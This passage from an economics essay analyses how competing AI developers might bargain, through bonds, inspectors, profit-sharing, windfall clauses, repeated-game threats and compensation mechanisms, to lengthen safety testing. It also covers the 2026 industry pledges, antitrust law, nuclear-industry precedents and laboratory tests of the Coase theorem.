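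Developers pay the bond in advance, so bankruptcy does not let them avoid it, whereas it can let them avoid damages after an accident. If a forfeited bond goes to the rival, the rival has a good reason to look for cheating but also a reason to allege it falsely, so a neutral inspector should decide when a developer forfeits the bond.

### Who is missing from the deal

The deal takes the developers only as far as their joint optimum. Third parties gain $117m per model from it without contributing anything, but still face $83m of expected harm. Extending testing to the social optimum of 5.5 months would save third parties another $52m and cost the developers $18m. Third parties can't bargain for this themselves, but a government could do so for them by paying the developers a little over $18m per model. The subsidy for a developer acting alone was $81m. The government could pay less here because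 the developers' deal already accounts for business stealing and rival harm, so the smaller payment works only if that deal holds.

Users are also left out of the bargain. If waiting cost them $135m a month, an agreement to test for 3.6 months would still gain the developers $26m per model and third parties $117m, but users would lose $236m. The agreement does more harm than good once waiting costs users more than about $82m a month. Competitors can therefore profit from an agreement that is bad for society even when it makes the product safer.

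### Mergers and shared stakes

If A and B merged, the new company would test for 3.6 months without a bond or an inspector. It would also face no competition and could raise its prices.

The developers could share profits without merging, but small stakes would add little testing. If each signs over a tenth of its profits to the other, both test for 2.0 months. If each signs over a quarter, they test for 2.4 months, and they reach 3.6 months only if each signs over half.

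Large technology companies already own parts of the leading AI developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft, which also builds its own models, holds roughly 27% of OpenAI. In the example, a developer with a 27% stake in its rival would test for 2.3 months, about two weeks longer than it would without the stake. The rival, which owns no part of the developer, would still test for only 1.8 months. Even this small effect depends on the owner considering its investment when it plans its releases.

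OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a more drastic promise, usually called the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause was still in the published charter after OpenAI restructured itself in late 2025, but it is weak as a contract because OpenAI decides which projects qualify, the details are left for later, and no rival has given anything in return that would let it hold OpenAI to the promise. The clause also applies only near the end of a race, when the pressure to hurry may already have caused harm.

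### Promising to give the prize away

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread AI's benefits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack argue that it could also make a race between developers safer.

They build on an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A quantity called enmity, e, measures how bad a firm considers losing to a rival, compared with a disaster. If the firms know one another's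 capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

A donation shrinks the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the firms think giving the prize to charity is 30% as bad as a disaster. According to Bova and colleagues' formulas, a promise to donate 68% of the prize reduces the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80 despite the donation, because it no longer risks losing everything. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.64.

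Firms can also sign the clause before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' standard case with two firms, the risk of disaster is 23% without a clause and zero if both pledge to donate the whole prize. Each firm expects to gain from signing as long as it considers the donation less than about 42% as bad as a disaster. That limit rises with more competitors or smaller leads, so firms have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that no firm would be bound alone.

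In the race model, a promise about profits leads to full safety, but this result depends on the assumption that delay hurts a firm only by reducing its chance of winning. In the running example, a developer also loses $25m for every month it waits, so it would stop testing before the risk reached zero. A leader that is far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway has no reason to sign. A company that has pledged most of its profits may also find it hard to raise money from investors, who don't appear in the model. Bova and colleagues worry that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise.

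### Slowing down without a contract

Developers that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a contract. Suppose A and B each release a long series of models, and each permanently returns to 1.8 months of testing once it discovers that the other has cheated. Cheating then gains a developer $23.4m on each model released before discovery and costs it $26.2m on each model after. If cheating is discovered before the next release, keeping the promise is more profitable for a developer that values a dollar earned on the next model at 47 cents or more today. The threshold rises to 69 cents if discovery takes two releases and 78 cents if it takes three.

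Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze the same kind of threat in a race to develop AI. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm is ahead of safety research. Once either is ahead, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms "pace" if they advance only as fast as safety research, and "race" if they go at full speed. At full speed, a firm raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

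The simplest case is a constant risk of disaster whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Two firms that start level with it then have these options:

| Yearly risk of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of position |

Suppose a firm running at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 15% a year. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace, so the firms will accept a risk of up to 5% a year for the faster growth. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 30%, so only a risk above 15% a year can rule out permanent racing.

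Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does so only if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing through a simple threat that if either goes faster, both will race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research and greater patience each make pacing easier to sustain.

Hidden capabilities weaken the threat. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not discover for months that a firm has been racing. With a one-year lag in the illustration, a cheating firm gains a lasting lead worth half a year of full-speed development before the rival reacts. If the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing can survive a lag of up to six months when the risk of disaster is 5.5% a year, one year when it is 6%, and almost six years when it is 10%. Below 5%, pacing fails even with immediate detection, and above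 15%, it can last whatever the lag. Letting outsiders observe unreleased models would help most when the risk is only slightly above 5%.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so at a risk of 4% a year they would race no matter how many other people the disaster killed. The model also assumes two firms that agree about the size of the risk. A threat of this kind would be harder to maintain with many competitors or differing estimates.

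### The pledges of September 2026

The closest real arrangements to such bargains began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Holland & Knight's legal guide, *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes his three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access to their systems similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on computing power for training. Finally, governments would seek worldwide coordination.

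Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who heads another developer, xAI, expressed support but announced no specific policy. Anthropic had not made its pledge conditional on OpenAI matching it. Neither company paid the other for its promise, and neither would owe the other anything if it withdrew. Both companies promised inspection, which is only one part of the bargain in the example, but they did not promise to test for longer.

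The developers don't pay each other either. Anthropic pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, while some nonprofit evaluators may cover their own costs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. An inspector that depends on a developer for business would be a poor judge of whether that developer should forfeit its bond.

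Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looks stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but can ask it to black out information in a few predefined categories. The threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model works only if the findings reach rivals and reveal how fast Anthropic is advancing, and a report on safety practices might not do that.

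OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with evaluators in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet to develop standards.

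Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duty. None of its four commitments sets a testing time, a payment or a penalty, so a developer could keep all four and still stop testing after 1.8 months. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

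Earlier pledges give little reason to expect more from those made in 2026. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to improve testing. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found that they were doing more red-teaming. But Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers, said it was unclear whether they would have done the same without the commitments. The 2026 pledges at least give outsiders access, and they could provide the inspections for a real bargain. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that developers and evaluators agree the science of evaluation is still far from able to ensure that AI systems behave as intended.

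### Antitrust law

A real bargain could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their good effects against their bad ones. But they usually condemn outright an agreement to limit output, whatever its purpose, and a promise between two competitors not to release a model for 3.6 months looks a lot like one.

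Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitment, verification and penalties for cheating make a deal work but are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists. Courts don't normally enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that cheated might get its bond back.

Safety may not be a sufficient defence under the rule of reason either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but developers would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. He recommends a narrow exception whose conditions exclude ordinary collusion.

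The form of the bargain affects the legal risk. Paying a rival to launch later resembles brand-name drug makers' payments to keep generic competitors off the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 can violate antitrust law. A merger would need to pass antitrust review. Felstead considers it more defensible for each developer to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order pauses. Even then, one firm's failed test could hold back another firm's product. Holland & Knight see less danger in joint safety research if each company sets its own timetable, but that avoids the legal problem by leaving out the promise about timing, the part of the bargain that would lengthen testing.

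Officials have been reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied in general terms that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that developers didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

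The disagreement is partly about what "safety cooperation" includes. US authorities said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that a useful model. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out, which would be a sensible first step for anyone drawing up a bargain.

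A law would be the surest solution. Felstead notes that if Congress required every developer to test for a minimum time, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy. Developers would have the common rule they wanted, and the government could set the minimum at 5.5 months because it would not be limited to what suits the companies. Amodei (2026) has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

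### What nuclear power companies agreed to

American nuclear power companies have shared the cost of accidents and inspected one another's plants for decades. The system is partly voluntary but depends on a law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The act requires the owners of a large reactor site to buy $500m of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166m per reactor, whoever was at fault, in instalments of about $25m a year. With some 95 reactors, these payments could raise about $16bn. They are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. Congress introduced them in 1975 to replace a government guarantee, and no accident has triggered them so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, ordinary insurance covered the roughly $70m in claims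 and costs.

The pool alone gives an owner little extra reason to be careful, because the owner pays the same whether the accident happens at its own reactor or someone else's. But the pool gives every owner a financial interest in how the others run their reactors.

In the running example, this interest changes what the developers would bargain for. Suppose the law made them split the $5bn of third-party harm after any accident. The developer at fault would then lose $4.5bn and its rival $3.5bn. Each would test for 3.5 months if acting alone. But together they would bear the full $8bn, so their joint optimum would rise to 5.5 months, the same as the social optimum. A bond equal to about $32m divided by the chance of detection would hold them to an agreement to test for that long.

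A larger pool makes the bargain more necessary. If six developers shared the $5bn equally, each would test for only 2.5 months without the bargain, because the other five would pay most of the cost of its accidents.

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. About every two years, INPO sends a team of experienced staff, many of them from other companies, to examine each plant. It grades the plants and shares the results with the companies' chief executives, but not with the public. The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and the cost of buying replacement power. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so running a plant badly embarrasses its owner and also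 raises the owner's insurance costs.

Joseph Rees describes how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). One of his cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's board, and senior executives left. Peer pressure seems to have been much more effective once a regulator had shown it would close a plant.

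Safety did improve. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every nuclear company joined, leaving no comparison group like Illinois in the fuel-tank study, and the federal regulator tightened its rules over the same period. Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, when utilities sold their reactors to companies that depended on market prices for electricity. The effect of the retrospective premiums is even harder to assess because owners have never had to pay them.

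The pool is also capped. Compensation and clean-up after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have cost several times $16bn, and after a US accident of that size Congress would have to decide who pays the costs above the cap. An AI pool with the same kind of cap would not cover the harm that matters most in the worst cases.

Nuclear companies also had an easier bargain to make. They shared the danger that one company's accident would turn the public against all of them, but there was almost no business stealing between them. In the 1980s most were utilities with their own territories, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to its neighbour. AI developers that copied the pool and the inspections would still compete for the same customers, so they would also need a bond or a common release rule.

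## When bargaining fails, and what experiments show

In the running example, developer B can pay developer A between $23.4m and $49.6m to test for 3.6 months instead of 1.8, and both are better off. This relies on the conditions behind Coase's result: A has a clear right to release, both developers know what longer testing is worth to each of them, there are only two of them, and neither can break a contract. Any of these conditions could fail among real AI developers.

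### Who has which right

A's longer testing gives B extra sales and a lower risk of accidents, and the law probably treats these two gains differently. No court would give B a right to be protected from a faster competitor. But if A's model breaks into B's systems, B might have a claim. It is much less clear whether A would have to pay for orders B lost because the accident made customers nervous about AI in general.

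This kind of doubt can block a deal. Suppose B expects the courts to make A pay for all rival harm. An accident would then cost A $3bn, so B expects A to test for 2.6 months anyway. B therefore offers at most $14m, the value of the extra sales, for the remaining month. A's lawyers expect A to owe B nothing, so A plans to stop at 1.8 months and wants at least $23.4m to test longer. They make no deal, even though both are sincere.

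A court ruling for either developer would help them reach a deal. They could agree on a payment between $8m and $14m if the court sided with B, or between $23.4m and $49.6m if it sided with A. A would test for 3.6 months in both cases. Among real developers, unclear rights would probably lead to lawsuits and lobbying over liability rather than offers of payment.

### Whether payment invites threats

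If A has the right to release whenever it likes, it could threaten to release without testing. Such a release would cost B $87m more than one after 1.8 months, so if B believed the threat, it would pay up to $137m for 3.6 months of testing.

B has good reason to doubt A's threat to release an untested model. Doing so would cost A $47m more than stopping at 1.8 months, because A bears part of the harm from its own accidents. But developers deal with one another repeatedly. If one untested release persuaded B to pay $25m more on each of A's next two models, A would recover slightly more than it lost, and third parties would face an additional $300m of expected harm. A company might also announce an advanced model it has no serious plan to build, hoping that someone would pay it to wait.

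Giving B a right to be safe would let B make the threats instead. B could refuse to allow any release, however well tested, unless A handed over most of its profit. Measuring payments from a fixed baseline, such as the industry's past testing times, would limit threats from both sides.

### What the other side doesn't know

A threat works better when the other side can't tell what the developer would do. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that private information can make bargaining fail even without threats.

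Suppose longer testing still costs A $23.4m and is worth $49.6m to B, but each knows only its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $120m. A secretly writes down the price it demands, and B the price it offers. If B's offer is at least as high as A's demand, A tests for 3.6 months and B pays A the midpoint of the two prices.

A has a reason to demand more than its cost, and B has a reason to offer less than its gain. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far each would go in an equilibrium of this procedure. With these figures:

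A's demand = $30m + 2/3 × $23.4m = $45.6m

B's offer = $10m + 2/3 × $49.6m = $43.1m

The offer is $2.5m too low, so the developers miss a deal worth $26.2m to them. In general, they make a deal only if it is worth at least $30m. Half of all possible pairs of figures would justify a deal, but only 28% of all pairs lead to one. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 84% of the possible gains.

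Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this case. More generally, if each side's value is private and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money or someone takes part against their own interest. Here the outsider would have to add $20m per negotiation on average, as much as the deals are worth to the developers. A government might still find this worthwhile, because it would get about 22 more deals from every hundred negotiations, and each would spare third parties $117m of expected harm.

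The developers don't need to know each other's exact figures. If A's cost were certain to be below $35m and B's gain certain to be above $40m, they could fix a price between those amounts and always agree. An auditor that could narrow the possible ranges this far would solve the problem without publishing anyone's accounts.

AI developers have a lot to hide from one another, including the sales they expect from a launch and the flaws their tests have found. They also disagree about the danger, which makes it even harder to agree on a price. One sign of this problem would be talks that stall over the price while each side exaggerates its costs. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a Danish study of waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. Coase's result did not hold there, which the study attributed to transaction costs, imperfect information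 and people who did not simply maximise their gains.

### Staying out of the deal

With more than two developers, some may prefer to let the others make the sacrifice. Suppose there are three, and each developer's harm to rivals and stolen sales are split equally between the other two. If all three sign an agreement, each tests for 3.6 months and gains $26.2m, as before.

If one developer stays out of the agreement, it still tests for 1.8 months. The other two ignore the benefits to the outsider, and their best agreement is to test for 2.7 months. Each of them gains $7m. The outsider gains $26.9m without testing any longer, slightly more than it would gain by signing.

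The problem gets worse quickly as the number of developers grows. The table assumes that rival harm and stolen sales stay the same in total, and that developers leave the agreement whenever they would gain by leaving:

| Developers in the market | Developers that stay in | Months they test | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 52% |
| 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 13% |

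Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson raised this objection to Coase in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). They assumed that people first decide whether to join the negotiation, and that everyone who joins bargains perfectly. In a large group, each person is tempted to stay out and enjoy what the others pay for, so the group often fails to get something that would benefit everyone.

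If a contract took effect only when everyone signed, like the windfall clause, the third developer would get nothing by staying out, provided the other two kept to that condition. But if it refused to sign, the other two would each gain $7m by making their own agreement and nothing by keeping to the condition. If the third developer expects them to make that agreement, the condition won't persuade it to sign.

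To outside observers, a developer that is staying out of an agreement can appear to support it without committing to it. Elon Musk's first response to Amodei's proposal fits this description, although his company later signed the White House Accord, which requires little of its signatories.

### Coalitions that keep breaking up

Sometimes developers are eager to join a deal but no deal lasts. Suppose any two of the three developers could gain $60m together by vouching for each other's tests and winning customers from the third. An agreement among all three would gain them $79m together, so it is still best for the group.

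If the three developers split the $79m equally, A and B can do better by leaving C and taking $30m each. C then offers B $35m to join it and keeps $25m for itself. A, left with nothing, makes C a better offer, and so on. No division of the $79m prevents this, because each pair must get at least $60m to stay. That adds up to $180m across the three pairs, which counts every developer twice, so the group would need $90m.

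Economists call this an empty core. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used it to challenge the Coase theorem with an example of two polluting factories and a laundry. When the factories had the right to pollute, no agreement was stable, but when they were liable for the damage, a stable agreement was possible. The allocation of rights therefore affected the outcome as well as who got richer.

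With the figures in the previous section, two developers would gain only $14m on their own, so an agreement between all three would be safe from this kind of separate deal. An agreement is at risk when a smaller group can profit at the expense of those it leaves out. A contract that nobody can leave without the others' consent would also stop the cycle, if all three sign it before any two sign a separate one.

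### When talk is free but promises don't bind

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that bargaining between firms can fail even if negotiation costs nothing. Their subject is automation. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s per task, but the worker then has less to spend, which costs the N firms in the market a total of ℓ in revenue. The firm bears only ℓ/N of this itself. It automates a share of its tasks equal to

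(s − ℓ/N) / k

where k measures how quickly further automation gets harder. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated

(s − ℓ) / k

With seven firms, a wage of 1 and one set of the paper's illustrative values (s = 0.70, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1), each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would earn more if each automated 35%. If six of the seven form a pact to maximise their joint profit, those six automate 40%. Only a pact of all seven lowers automation to 35%.

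Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons such a pact won't form. Every member gains by breaking it. Each firm's share of the damage is too small to make any single negotiation worthwhile. Rivals cannot see how much a firm has automated. And automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards does not undo it.

The argument about cheating applies to testing, because each developer's best choice is 1.8 months whatever the other does. But there are only a few leading developers, so each has a lot at stake in the others' decisions. B's $49.6m is plenty to negotiate over. Release dates are also public, even if test quality is not. And because developers keep releasing new models, a rival can respond to cheating on one model when it releases its next, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

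Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit the argument about cheating to non-binding agreements, so it doesn't apply to a binding contract. In their model, a pact among all the firms would work if the members kept to it. They conclude that the main obstacle is incentives, not the cost of negotiating. This is right about promises that nobody can enforce, but Coase's result assumes enforceable ones. He also counted checking that the other side keeps to a contract as a cost of bargaining, so a pact that fails because rivals can't see what a firm does fails for a reason he warned about.

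Such a contract may be hard to write, even where antitrust law allows it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out that contracts over joint actions can be burdensome to specify, because the parties may need terms for every combination of actions in every situation. A testing contract would have to define a month of testing for models that don't exist yet. Agreements that only transfer rewards, such as a share of profits, avoid this burden.

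Talk alone can be enough if each firm prefers to wait when it expects its rival to wait, because the firms then mainly need to reassure each other. This is the case in Choi and colleagues' model when the first firm gets 60% of the market. It is worth finding out whether developers are in this kind of race before designing bonds and inspections.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or 0.30 in the seven-firm case. They note that a tax authority can demand payroll and procurement records that rivals would never see. A regulator that imposed a tax or required testing would have the same advantage over a competitor trying to enforce a contract.

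### Promises that create new temptations

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie let players make binding promises in advance of any payments that depend on what the players do. They found that the result isn't always efficient, even with full information and free contracts.

Suppose a developer that launches while its rival is still testing earns an extra $10m from customers who would otherwise have bought from nobody. If both developers test for 3.6 months, each still gains $26.2m compared with no deal. But A could instead pay B $23.4m to test for 3.6 months and stop at 1.8 months itself. Its gain would be

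$49.6m + $10m − $23.4m = $36.2m

B might try to prevent this by promising A money for longer testing, but A can cancel the incentive by committing to hand the money back. B can likewise launch first by paying A to wait. Each can therefore get $36.2m by making its own promises, while testing for 3.6 months yields only $52m for the two together, so no set of promises gives both developers enough to keep them testing that long.

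The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand that each may reward only the other's testing and may not return a reward. Each would then have to offer the other about $33.4m, the amount a developer gains by launching early against a careful rival. Both would test for 3.6 months, and the payments would cancel out.

### Naming a price for each other

Coase described what the parties would agree on but not how they would find the price. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposed a procedure called the compensation mechanism. Applied to A's testing, it has three steps:

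1. A and B each name a price for a month of A's testing, at the same time.
2. A decides how long to test and receives the price that B named for each month.
3. B pays the price that A named for each month. A also pays a small fine if the two prices differ.

If both name $30m, A tests for 4.6 months. At that point, another month is worth only $20m to B ($15m in sales and $5m in avoided harm), but B is paying $30m for it. B would do better by naming a lower price, which makes A stop sooner. A then has to lower its own price to avoid the fine.

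If both name $18m, A stops at 3.0 months, when another month is worth $26m to B. B wants more testing at that price, so it names a higher one. They both keep their prices only if each names $23.3m. A then tests for 3.6 months, which is the joint optimum, because another month at that point is worth exactly $23.3m to B.

A's price determines what B pays, and B's price determines what A receives, so B can't reduce its bill by naming a low price and A can't increase its income by naming a high one. Apart from the fine, each side's price affects only what the other side does or pays.

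Paying for every month of A's testing would cost B $84m, including 1.8 months that A would have tested anyway. B gains only $49.6m, so it would refuse to take part. If B pays only for the months after 1.8, it pays $41m, which is within the range both accept. Alternatively, each developer could pay the other under the same mechanism, and since they are identical, the payments would cancel out.

Both developers must know what A's testing is worth to B, and B must be able to predict how A will respond to a price. The regulator running the mechanism needs to know only the prices and how long A tests. The mechanism therefore solves the regulator's information problem, but not the problem of private information between the parties that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

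Repetition can partly replace this knowledge. A could name whatever price B named last time, while B raised its price when it wanted more testing and lowered it when it wanted less. If B's adjustments were small, the prices would settle at the right level. This would be slow for AI developers, who release only a few major models a year, and each new model might change the right price.

An official who handles the money also has to watch for collusion. If B names a high price and A a low one, the official has to pay A more than B pays in. The fine for naming different prices must be large enough to make collusion unprofitable.

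The developers' prices don't include harm to third parties. A government could join the mechanism and name a price for that harm. At 5.5 months of testing, another month is worth $18.1m to B and $15.6m to third parties. B and the government would together pay A $33.75m a month, the same as the subsidy that leads to the social optimum. But the government would need its own estimate of the harm, which the mechanism was meant to make unnecessary.

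### Bargaining in the laboratory

The economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the lawyer Matthew Spitzer published early tests of the Coase theorem in 1982. In the two-person version, a coin toss decided which student would control the outcome. The controller could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing, or the pair could choose an outcome worth $14 in total and agree on how to share it. Most pairs chose the $14. Many split it equally, so the controller received $7 after giving up a guaranteed $12. The Coase theorem correctly predicted the choice, but not how the students would divide the money.

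Hoffman and Spitzer later tested groups of up to 20 people and found that most still reached efficient agreements. This is encouraging evidence that large groups can negotiate, but it doesn't answer Dixit and Olson. The experimenters assigned people to the groups, so nobody could stay out and benefit from a deal that others had made.

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found a less favourable result (cited in Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005, *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*). People traded consumer goods much less than the Coase theorem predicts, because they valued a thing more once they owned it. A developer might likewise demand more to give up a right to release early than it would have paid for that right.

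The choice two developers face over testing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) tested a simple form of the compensation mechanism in such a game. Before choosing, each player could promise to pay the other for cooperating. Mutual cooperation earned the players 6 and 7 units, mutual defection earned them 3 and 4, and a player who defected alone earned 9 or 11. According to Charness and colleagues, allowing promises raised cooperation from 26% to 50%. Andreoni and Varian also found some evidence that a taste for cooperation and fairness influenced the players.

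Charness and colleagues ran a larger test with 144 students recruited for high grades or a background in mathematics or science. Each student played 25 rounds with changing, anonymous partners and earned about $15 in an hour. In each of the three versions of the game, two groups of 16 could promise payments and a third group could not.

| | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments | Both cooperated after adequate payments |
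|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 16% | 54% | 54% |
| Game 2 | 18% | 68% | 60% |
| Game 3 | 11% | 43% | 29% |

The last column covers rounds in which the promised payments were in the range where both players could in theory be expected to cooperate. Both did so in only 45% of these rounds overall. In these games, adequate payments made cooperation the best response to a partner who cooperated, but defection remained the best response to one who defected, so players still had to trust each other.

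Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower when the payment only just made up for what a player could gain by defecting than when it was more generous. In the running example, an offer of exactly $23.4m would be a mistake, because it leaves the other developer indifferent. Mutual cooperation was also more common when the two players promised equal amounts. Players responded to the amount they were offered, but the amount they had promised the other player had no detectable effect on their choice.

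Promised payments have also worked in a game where one player decides whether to trust another with money. In *Contracting in the trust game*, Bracht (2010) let the player who would later divide the money offer to pay the other for cooperating. When an efficient outcome was possible, the players reached it two-thirds of the time. Concerns about fairness got in the way, as did crowding out, in which payment weakens people's other reasons to cooperate. A safety team that tests carefully out of conviction might respond badly if its company started treating testing as a paid service to a rival.

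*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) used an evolutionary simulation in which players could agree in advance on the compensation owed for breaking a deal. These agreements produced substantial cooperation as long as arranging them did not reduce players' payoffs too much.

### Learning what a deal is worth

The students knew every payoff before they chose. Scheid and colleagues instead analyse an upstream firm that repeatedly chooses among several actions that also affect a downstream firm. Both firms have to learn by trial and error what each action earns them on average.

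If the firms can't pay each other, the upstream firm gradually learns which action is best for itself and sticks to it. When that isn't the best action for the two together, their joint loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If payments are possible, the downstream firm can offer money for a particular action and observe whether the upstream firm takes it. Scheid and colleagues construct a strategy for making these offers under which the average joint loss per round shrinks towards zero. The strategy works with any upstream firm whose own learning method eventually performs about as well as its best available action.

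For AI developers, a round would be a model release, and there may not be enough releases to learn from. Even if developers tested only up to the private optimum, there would be a 44% chance of no accident in 20 releases, so B would learn very little about what A's testing is worth. Sales data would arrive faster, so the developers might learn the cost of business stealing long before they learned the cost of accidents. A could also turn down good offers early to make B pay more later, and a strategy designed for an upstream firm that simply learns may not work against this.

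### What student subjects cannot show

Students in these experiments read their payoffs from a sheet of paper, and a computer carried out their promises. An AI developer has to estimate its payoffs and may have to sue to collect a promised payment. In Charness and colleagues' games, each player also learned afterwards whether the other had cooperated, but a developer might never find out that a rival had skipped the last month of testing.

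In the same games, students earned only about 40 cents per round. Companies bargaining over tens of millions of dollars would hire people to calculate the right offer, which might prevent some of the students' mistakes. But the companies would also have much more to gain from bluffing, whereas the students had nothing to bluff about because both players knew all the figures.

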